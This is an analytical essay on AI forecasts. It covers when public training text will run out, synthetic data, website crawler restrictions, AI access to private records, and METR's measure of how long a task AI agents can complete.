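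The stock of public text also grows. In 2022, Epoch AI expected the public to write about 7% more each year, based on the number of people online, and professionals to write 4% to 5% more, in line with the world economy. In 2024, its researchers were surprised to find that Google's index had shown no upward trend over the past decade. Pages may be disappearing about as fast as people add them, or Google may be limiting the size of its index.

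Epoch AI estimated the demand for training text by combining two projections. One continues the past growth of training sets, and the other is based on how much text would make the best use of expected computing power. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per model parameter, so a developer with 100 times the computing power should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. The resulting growth is about 2.4-fold a year.

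If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and the largest training set has 15 trillion and grows 2.5-fold a year, the set must grow twentyfold to match the stock, which takes ln 20 / ln 2.5, or about 3.3 years. Doubling the stock adds ln 2 / ln 2.5 years, or nine months. If the original stock instead grows by 7% a year, it lasts about three months longer. The table shows how long the stock lasts under other assumptions, with the training set still starting at 15 trillion tokens and no growth in the stock.

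| Stock (tokens) | Sets grow 1.7-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 300 trillion | 5.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 7.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.2 years |

The lowest and highest growth rates both come from Epoch AI. The 2022 version of its forecast had language datasets doubling every 16 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year, while its later page on dataset sizes gives 3.7-fold a year. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, switching between these rates moves the date when text runs out by more than three years. At 2.5-fold growth, the stock would have to be about twenty times larger to move the date that much.

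### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

Epoch AI attributes most of the change to two experimental findings. In 2022 its researchers thought that good training text was an even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Other experiments showed that a model can be trained on the same text several times and still learn almost as much from each pass, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

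Together, these changes raise the original estimate from about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure. If use grows 2.5-fold a year, a stock thirty times larger lasts about 3.7 years longer, close to the four-year shift in the central date.

Developers often train small models on more text than the 20-token rule recommends, which brings the date forward. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it, so a smaller model can be more profitable even if it needs extra text to perform well. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the recommended ratio. With the same computing power, training at 100 times the ratio means using a model a tenth of the size and ten times as much text. Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock by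 2027 if they trained at five times the ratio, and by 2025 if they trained at 100 times.

The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand. Llama 3's training set passed the researchers' estimate of 11 trillion tokens of available high-quality text in April 2024, within months of the forecast's central date. Developers could keep enlarging their training sets because there was far more usable text than that estimate.

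### What happens after the text is used up

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the first version of the forecast, gives about a 20% chance that a lack of training data will significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The figure came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. The researchers expected high-quality text to run out within about three years, but they never claimed that progress would stop at that point.

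One reason is that developers can keep making models larger on a fixed amount of text. The 2024 version uses a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, leaving out the part that no model could ever remove:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If D stays at 300 trillion, a larger N shrinks the first term but not the second, so the gains eventually level off. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that growing the model alone could improve performance by as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would with ample text, though it would take between 100 and 1,000 times the compute. They expect this to keep progress going, at a slowing pace, for three to six more years. If the text ran out in 2028, the plateau would come between 2031 and 2034, even if every other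 remedy failed.

### Training on machine-written text

The most discussed remedy is synthetic data, which is training material written by AI. Its best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rare parts of what people write. Suppose one text in 100 is in an unusual dialect, and a model writes 100 texts to train its successor. Even if each text has the correct 1% chance of being in the dialect, there is a 37% chance that none will be. The dialect would then be missing from the successor's training data, and from that of any model trained only on the successor's writing. Real training sets are vastly larger, so the first things to disappear are much rarer than one in 100.

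Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in several types of model in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, as The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) explains. 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a Korean news article, adds that the models lost information about the original distribution within a few generations and began to produce rambling text. However, these models were trained repeatedly and indiscriminately on AI output. Developers can instead keep the human text and add filtered synthetic text, so the result is more a warning against indiscriminate training than evidence of a limit on synthetic data as a remedy.

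Developers clearly don't see model collapse as a reason to avoid synthetic data. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) lists Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama series and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models trained partly on it. The start-up Writer built its Palmyra X 004 almost entirely from synthetic sources for a reported $700,000, compared with an estimated $4.6 million for a similar model trained on real data. This is good evidence that synthetic data saves money, but weaker evidence that it can replace human text for the most capable models, because a cheap model can learn from a stronger model's writing, while the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

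AI text is also getting into the web by accident. The AI Downside cites a Pew finding that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. This makes filtering harder but barely changes the date when text runs out. If a third of the stock's 7% annual growth were worthless, the text in the worked example would run out only about a month sooner, because nearly all of that text already exists.

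### Tasks with checkable answers

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, described the basic difficulty with synthetic data in a livestream, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. If a model writes an essay and grades itself, he asked, "how do you know if it … hallucinated the answer or it's a real answer?" A model that trains on its own hallucinations may become more confident in them.

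The difficulty largely disappears when a program can check the answer. A computer can generate a million equations, let a model attempt them, and keep only the correct solutions for training. A similar method works for software, since a test can show whether a program runs as intended. Villalobos and colleagues cite a system that learned chess and shogi by playing against itself and one that learned to solve olympiad geometry problems without human demonstrations. In 2024 Epoch AI thought that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where checking is easiest.

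These results show that a lack of human text need not hold back AI in mathematics or programming. They provide much less evidence about biography or history, where the right answer depends on what happened and a program can't work it out.

Experts can supply some of the missing checks, but it takes them time. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a project by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the data company Snorkel AI to find patients with HER-2-positive disease. Clinical specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them using 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model classified HER-2 status correctly 93% of the time. The result is encouraging for a narrow task, but it doesn't show that the method would improve a general model.

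In 2024, Epoch AI noted that AI companies were spending far more on computing power than on data, and it expected the balance to shift as data became scarce. Snorkel AI's valuation has since tripled in a year to more than $3.5 billion, which broadly fits that forecast.

### Reading the same text again

Unlike oil, text isn't used up when developers use it. A developer with 100 trillion good tokens can train on them three times, which works nearly as well as training once on 300 trillion different tokens. After the first few passes, each additional one presumably teaches the model less, because it has already learned most of what the text contains.

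In the worked example, a twofold gain from repetition delays the date when text runs out by nine months, and a fivefold gain delays it by 21 months. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from repetition, so repeated reading can't also push back the 2028 date unless new methods allow many more useful passes than the researchers assumed.

Choosing text more carefully seems to help less. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study in which selection helped about as much as having 20% more data, which would delay the date when public text runs out by two to three months.

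### Images and video

Pictures and video could add a great deal of training material, but the amount depends on how many tokens each image counts as. Villalobos and colleagues choose about 30, roughly midway on a logarithmic scale between an estimate of three and the hundreds that image-reading systems use. People take perhaps two trillion photos a year, so ten years of photos come to several hundred trillion tokens, about as much as the usable text.

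Epoch AI's researchers count each second of video as one image, or 30 tokens. Users upload about a trillion seconds to YouTube each year. The researchers estimate that ten years of uploads contain 100 trillion tokens, but their own inputs give 300 trillion. This error shifts their forecast by a little over a year at most. A bigger doubt is whether a language model can learn anything from the pictures that it can't learn from the speech. If it can't, a second of video is worth at most four or five tokens.

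The experimental evidence is modest. The researchers cite a 2023 study that found some synergy between text and several other kinds of data when a model trained on an even mix of the two. Video has the clear advantage that people can make far more of it on demand. If the seven billion image sensors manufactured in 2020 all recorded constantly, they could produce about 1,000 times the web's existing stock of video in a year, though most of it would show very little worth learning.

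The researchers estimate that private messages and closed social networks hold about another two quadrillion tokens, but privacy law and divided ownership make most of that text unavailable.

### Claims that the limit has already arrived

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", according to a report of the talk reproduced by Low (2024). Soon afterwards, Musk said AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in the previous year. In October 2025, Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, said, "We've already run out of data" (ArnoldIT, *AI and Data Exhaustion*, 2025).

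Training sets kept growing after the first two of these claims. The table lists the largest language training sets in Epoch AI's data from Llama 3 onwards, except for one doubtful entry discussed below.

| Date | Model | Tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3-70B | 15 trillion | 5% |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 18 trillion | 6% |
| Early April 2025 | Llama 4 | 30 trillion | 10% |
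| Late April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 36 trillion | 12% |

When Sutskever spoke, the largest training set in these data was about 6% of Epoch AI's estimated stock, and the largest size doubled within five months. Musk's claim is therefore hard to defend if he meant it literally. Sutskever's is easier to defend because he was talking about supply. He said that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet, which is also the premise of Epoch AI's model. He added that existing data could still take AI further.

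Developers may also have run out of useful new text even though they have trained on only a small part of what exists. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, so a developer can download most of the open web and discard most of it. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told 아시아경제 that models had already gone through most public web data and that adding more now brings in low-quality text that is duplicated or reworked. If he is right, the remaining text is much less useful per token than the text already used.

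Models have kept improving. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 67% in the ten months to September 2026. Models can't search the web during that test, so they must have learned the answers in training. Larger models may have retained more of the same text, so the gain doesn't show that developers found more. The length of software tasks that models can finish has also grown quickly, but much of that work has checkable results, so a shortage of human writing would affect this kind of progress least.

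People still claim that scaling is running into trouble. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relays one such claim from a Stanford-based study published in November 2026. Even if returns are falling, the cost of chips and electricity could be the cause as easily as a shortage of text.

### Whether the forecast can be judged

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast was wrong on its most quoted point, that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Developers could still find more, and Epoch AI replaced the estimate in 2024. It is too early to judge the 2022 forecast's 20% chance of a significant slowdown by 2040.

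It's too early to judge the 2024 forecast, whose 80% range runs from 2026 to 2032. Demand was on track in the first year, as the largest known training set grew 2.4-fold between April 2024 and April 2025. If it then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 300 trillion tokens, the entire stock of public text, in the summer of 2027. The data after April 2025 are harder to interpret. Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, released that summer, used only 16 and 23 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, but gives 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model released the same day. The larger figure may be an error or a rough estimate. The list has no models from 2026, and the companies with the strongest models seldom publish the size of their training sets.

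Even a published training set size might not show how much of the stock a developer has used. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which presents Epoch AI's series, defines the size of a training set as the number of unique data points. The stock of 300 trillion tokens includes repeated reading, so a developer could use it up with a set of 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 12% of the full 300 trillion, but 24% to 60% of the unique total. Some of those tokens may also be synthetic and so not use up any human text.

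The estimate of the stock could also change again. Villalobos told SAP that the date might slip further, partly because some small but very good sources remain. (SAP's article treats 2028 as the start of the range, but it is the middle.) With training datasets growing 2.5-fold a year, a small source would delay the date by weeks. Another revision as large as the one in 2024 would delay it by years, and would probably have to come from a discovery about how models learn, as that one did.

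A fair test of the forecast would be to fix the stock at 300 trillion tokens and check whether, by the end of 2032, any developer has trained a model on that much human-written public text, counting repeats. Outsiders could do this only if developers published how many unique tokens they used, how many times they trained the model on them, and what share of them people had written.

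## Forecasts of access to restricted, private and unrecorded information

Epoch AI's forecast treats public text as available to anyone who can download it, but a website's owner can ask developers not to use the site's text. Hospitals and companies keep most of their records off the public web, and people have never written down much of what they know about their workplaces. Researchers have measured how fast websites are restricting access and projected the trend, but the forecasts about private and unwritten information rest on individual judgment.

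### The projection in *Consent in Crisis*

Most websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automatic programs, or crawlers, may copy. A site can name particular crawlers in it, such as GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. Crawlers can ignore the file. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) uses archived copies to trace how these files and sites' terms of service changed from January 2016 to April 2024. It covers about 14,000 sites that supplied text to three public collections of training text. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample.

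They counted a site's text as restricted by robots.txt if the file completely blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or a web archive. They counted it as restricted by terms of service if the terms included any ban on crawling or AI use. The last column below adds their projected rise to the 2024 range.

| Text restricted | April 2024 | Projected rise in a year | Implied for April 2025 |
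|---|---|---|---|
| By robots.txt, all text | 5–7% | 2–4 points | 7–11% |
| By robots.txt, largest sources | 20–33% | 7–11 points | 27–44% |
| By terms of service, all text | 45–55% | 6–10 points | 51–65% |

A year earlier, robots.txt had restricted only about 1% of all text and less than 3% of text from the largest sources.

The projection comes from a standard statistical method called SARIMA. It predicts each month's change from recent changes, recent forecasting errors and a repeating seasonal pattern, which here lasts six months. The method ignores why sites restrict crawlers. Most of the rise came after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot would obey robots.txt, so the model had less than a year of relevant data after seven years of little change. Website owners also have no obvious reason to follow a six-month cycle.

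### Checking it against later measurements

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) provide the closest check in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, and removed everything from sites that disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. This shrank the collection by 8%, which is within the range projected for all text, although the projection was for three months later.

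The projected pace also looks about right. According to Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), the share of sites naming GPTBot in robots.txt rose from 2.9% in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025, an increase of about 55%. Longpre and colleagues' projection for all text is also an increase of roughly half. The GPTBot figures are only rough support for the projection, because some sites name a crawler to allow it in.

Their projection for the largest sources is harder to check, because most later studies count sites instead of text.

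| Date | Sample | Share of sites blocking |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2,000 largest sources of training text | 26.5% |
| April 2024 | Random sources of training text | 3.4% |
| August–September 2025 | 1,000 most visited sites | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
| August–September 2025 | Million most visited sites | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five European countries | 0.7–3.8%, by country |
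| October 2026 | Random sample of Slovak sites | 4.3% |

The 2025 figures come from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), and the 2026 figures from *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026). Large sites are closed to crawlers far more often than small ones. Ordinary sites don't look much more closed in 2026 than in 2024, although the samples differ too much to be sure.

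Even among news sites, estimates of how many block AI crawlers depend on which outlets the researchers count. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34% of 3,668 news outlets blocked GPTBot. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found that 64% of newspapers blocked at least one AI crawler by name. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that roughly 75% of the publishers it studied had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

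Estimates of how many sites have restrictive terms of service differ even more. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive terms on 15.7% of randomly chosen sites. Lawenda looked only for clauses that opt out of text mining or AI training, and estimated that they appear on less than 0.1% of sites in each of the five countries he studied. A forecast that "half the web will forbid AI training in its terms" could prove right or badly wrong depending on whether a general ban on crawling counts as forbidding AI training.

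### Defaults, deals and courts

Much of the change in these figures comes from a few companies. In August or September 2026, Shoptet, which hosts online shops, began telling crawlers by default not to use its customers' pages for AI training. This default accounts for 78% of the opt-outs that Lawenda found on Czech sites. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. When site owners have to turn on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a provider's sites have it on. No analysis of earlier robots.txt files could have predicted Shoptet's decision, and the company could reverse it just as quickly.

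Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, made a larger change in July 2025. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on the company's blog, says that Cloudflare now blocks training crawlers by default from websites that newly join its network. Lawenda instead describes this as a question Cloudflare asks new customers. Unlike robots.txt, a network block stops the crawlers that Cloudflare can identify. Network blocks don't appear in robots.txt files, so surveys of those files miss them.

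Licensing deals increase access, but usually for one buyer at a time. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including the Washington Post and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. Longpre and colleagues' method would count such a newspaper as restricted, although OpenAI can read it. Weiss and colleagues say Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies because it uses one crawler for both search and AI, and few sites can risk disappearing from its search results. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has an interest in this complaint. Still, access varies by company, so a forecast of "AI's access to the web" has to specify which company it covers.

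European Union law lets developers mine public web pages unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Lawenda notes that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default opt-out counts as the rights holder's own decision. If courts decide that it doesn't, most Czech opt-outs could lose their legal effect even if no website changes.

### What closed websites cost a model

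Losing closed sites seems to have done little harm so far. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, on FineWeb-Edu with and without the sites that had opted out. The model trained without those sites averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, compared with 42.5% for the other. Removing another 1,158 news publishers also made almost no difference, apparently because other sites republish the same facts.

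The models trained without those sites did worse on information from tables and lists and on false claims designed to fool them. Adding back medical sites that had opted out improved the models' medical knowledge. Specialised publishers are harder to replace than newspapers. A larger model might lose more because it can absorb more rare detail.

The closures don't move Epoch AI's date much. With training sets growing 2.5-fold a year, losing 8% of the stock brings the date forward by about a month. Obeying every restriction in sites' terms would remove 45% of the stock and bring the date forward by about eight months.

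### Reading the web while working

An assistant needs access to a website when it looks something up there, regardless of what its developer collected for training. Website owners have been somewhat more willing to allow this than to allow crawling for training. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 6.5% of the million most visited sites blocked the crawler that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, while 10.6% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Shoptet's default allows search, forbids training and neither allows nor forbids use in AI answers.

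This tolerance may not last. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that crawling triggered by users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, and that one large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertising on new sites. Such pages gain nothing when a program reads them on someone's behalf. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that robots.txt can't state a price, so an owner willing to sell access can only allow or refuse it. Paid crawling could reopen some of these pages to agents.

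One forecast in this area has already proved too cautious. In March 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that bots wouldn't make up half of web traffic until the end of 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Within months, Weiss and colleagues reported that bots had passed that share. But traffic includes refused requests, so it measures attempts to use the web rather than successful access.

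### Answering from a hospital's records

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant whether a patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin. Before it can give a reliable answer:

1. Someone must have recorded the reaction.
2. The record must be in a form that software can read, which a handwritten note in a filing cabinet is not.
3. The hospital's record system must have a connection that the assistant can use, and the supplier of that system must allow it.
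4. The hospital needs a legal basis for letting the AI company process the data, and a contract that covers storage, training and leaks.
5. The assistant must know who is asking and show only what that person may see.
6. It must find the right patient and the right entry, and notice if two entries conflict.

A firm's files raise the same problems. The fifth step is easy to underestimate, because an assistant with access to everything could tell a receptionist what the chief executive earns. Many firms also have old folders that anyone can open but nobody looks in, and a good search tool would expose their contents.

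A better model helps mainly with the sixth condition, and somewhat with the second if it can read scans. If each condition holds in 80% of hospitals and they are independent, all six hold in about 26%. A perfect model that guaranteed only the sixth would raise that to 33%. The conditions tend to go together, since a well-run hospital probably meets several of them. But the hospital would still need a lawyer's approval even with a good enough model.

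A forecast about "access to medical records" should specify which institutions would grant access and what they would allow. For example, a forecaster could predict whether, by the end of 2028, at least half of a country's public hospitals will let doctors query full patient records through an AI assistant. A health ministry could check the result with a survey.

### Doing the taxes

The closest thing to a dated forecast about private records concerns taxes. Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they expected reliable computer-using agents by the end of 2026. A user could tell one to do their taxes, and it would go through emails, shopping orders and work messages, ask people for missing invoices and submit the form. In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do his small business's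 taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week.

Patel gives three technical reasons for the later date. A system may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which slows training. Models have no huge archive of recorded computer use to learn from, as they had for writing. Even ideas that look simple take years to get right.

The task also depends on permission, which none of these reasons covers. Patel can give an agent access to his own email, but a shop may not want one in his account. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that in August 2026 a US federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts. The dispute was largely about the developer's choice not to have the agent identify itself. The ruling helps such agents for now, but lifting a preliminary injunction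 doesn't settle the case. If retailers eventually win, a system with all the skill that Patel's forecast requires could still be unable to collect the receipts.

### Learning how an office works

In the same essay, Patel argued that models have a more basic problem than lack of access, which is that they start each session with the same abilities, however often a user corrects them. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to make them useful for his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models five out of ten. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

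He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes, which he argued could never be good enough. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand a channel as well as a human editor would.

His only argument for 2032 in particular is that seven years is a long time in AI, since the first GPT model was about seven years old when he made the forecast. He also expects progress to slow after 2030, when developers can no longer quadruple their computing power each year. If that slowdown applies to learning on the job, most of his 50% probability must fall before about 2030.

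One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, agreed with most of this in reply but put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. He expects AI that writes excellent code to speed up research enough to produce the missing method within the year.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about the nature of the problem, arguing that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that lack of learning isn't what holds models back on most tasks. In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler attributed the trouble to Patel's inexperience with the tools. That may explain some poor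 transcripts, but an assistant that takes an employer far more than a hundred hours to train isn't learning as an employee does.

A simpler answer is to give the model a longer memory. Patel conceded that models pick up his style within a session after he has rewritten a few paragraphs. A system could keep the whole history in its context or store a summary of it. Patel objected that summaries lose the important part. Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary had left out the reason for the change. Greenblatt thought it plausible that better learning would come from building on what models already do within a session.

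Memory will probably work better for office routines than for Patel's editing. A system can store a rule like "Finance rejects invoices without a project code" in one line, without learning anything in Patel's sense, but an editor's feel for a good clip is much harder to write down. Somebody still has to tell the system the rule. Even a model that learned as fast as a person would miss what colleagues decide over lunch unless the firm recorded their conversations, and many employees would object to that.

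In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that developers were paying a whole industry to build practice environments for browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that if they weren't, human-level AI was not imminent. These are not the only two possibilities, because Patel himself had predicted in June that a poor early version of such learning would come first, and developers could sensibly use practice environments to fill the gaps in it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate that autumn, telling Patel that agents able to work like an employee or intern would more likely take a decade, according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI.

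### Whether capable agents will find a way

Some people expect access to stop mattering once agents are good enough, because agents could ask for passwords and local knowledge as new employees do. Bricken told Patel that even if AI progress stalled, AI would automate office jobs within five years because data on them was easy enough to collect. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

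Restrictions on the public web already fail to block all access. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues still found passages from the New York Times in their text after removing every site that had opted out, because other sites had copied them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 ignored robots.txt, four times the earlier share. TollBit has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells paywalls for bots, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed robots.txt. The findings could both be true, since TollBit counts many more kinds of bot. The optimists are probably right that a system that keeps searching will find a copy of a public fact somewhere.

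The argument is much weaker for private records. A more persuasive agent may get more answers from colleagues, but persuasion doesn't make it lawful for a hospital to release a patient's file. More capable agents can also make owners more cautious, as the default blocks on agents suggest. An employer gives an employee a password partly because it can dismiss or sue them for misusing it. It is less clear who would be held responsible if an agent misused one.

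Forecasters can still make useful predictions by making them conditional. For example, a forecaster might predict that if a regulator approves AI assistants for patient records by 2027, a third of hospitals will use one by 2029. This separates the guess about how quickly hospitals will adopt the assistants from the guess about the regulator's decision. Surveys of earlier hospital software could inform the adoption estimate, but predicting the decision requires someone who knows the regulator.

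## METR's trend in task length as a forecast of multistep work

An AI agent can ruin a long task by making one early mistake. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this idea to argue that language models were doomed. They write answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, he reasoned, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

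Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%, but a system with the higher rate would still complete 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

However, the formula treats every error as final, and in real work an agent can often undo its mistakes. When code crashes, programmers and coding agents read the error message and try again. If a system errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors, it does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. Errors in single tokens matter even less, because a clumsy word rarely makes an answer false.

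Because the success probabilities of individual steps multiply, a small gain in per-step reliability can also greatly increase the number of steps a system can complete. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it can complete ln s / ln p steps with success rate s.

| Right at each step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
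| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of single steps, so models can seem to stall on short questions while the length of task they can complete grows fast.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues make the same calculation in their 2025 paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then test whether a model's error rate stays constant. To keep planning and knowledge out of the task, they gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Small models that did a single turn perfectly still got the total wrong after enough turns, while larger models kept it correct for much longer.

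Accuracy fell as the task went on, so these models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones, and making the models larger didn't fix this. The effect resembles Chakrabarti's finding that one fabricated claim makes the next more likely. But models trained to reason before answering didn't show it. They could also do far more steps in one go, over 1,000 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

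Three months earlier, researchers at Apple had published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that such models don't really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models coped with stacks of moderate height, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt contained the method for solving it. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

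A small, steady error rate would produce a similar collapse. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve six discs (63 moves) 53% of the time, eight discs (255 moves) 8% of the time, and ten discs (1,023 moves) almost never. A steady error rate can't explain why the models wrote less reasoning, but it means a sudden drop to zero is weak evidence of a sudden loss of ability.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began partly as a joke and listed Claude Opus as an author. He pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that writing out every move for the tallest towers would exceed the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models handled 15 discs. His objection to the river-crossing puzzles is decisive, but the one about output limits is weaker, because a ten-disc solution takes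 only about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move.

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system used a small, cheap model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model only the current position and returned one move, so a record of old mistakes couldn't lead to new ones. The system chose every move by a vote among several calls. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three calls cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, which raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 97%.

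This disproves the claim that small errors must make a language model fail at any long task. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and every step had the same form and a single right answer. Few jobs are divided into steps like that, so forecasting AI's performance on ordinary work requires tests on more varied tasks.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR proposed such a test, combining three sets of tasks, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, and the hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, covers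 much of the range between them.

A model's time horizon then takes three steps to calculate.

1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. One hour and four hours, for example, average to two. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
2. It runs the model on each task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs for the original study, and METR now uses six.
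3. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%, to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than the people whose times define the horizon. A large amount of work doesn't always count as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

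METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take its human testers, and METR acknowledges that these testers had fairly weak incentives. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much this could matter by comparing models' success rates with people's instead of with a fixed 50%. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's testers, which produces the horizon in the title. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon falls to 35.9 minutes. The date at which models match people moves much less, from early to late 2026, because models were improving quickly.

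### The record to November 2026

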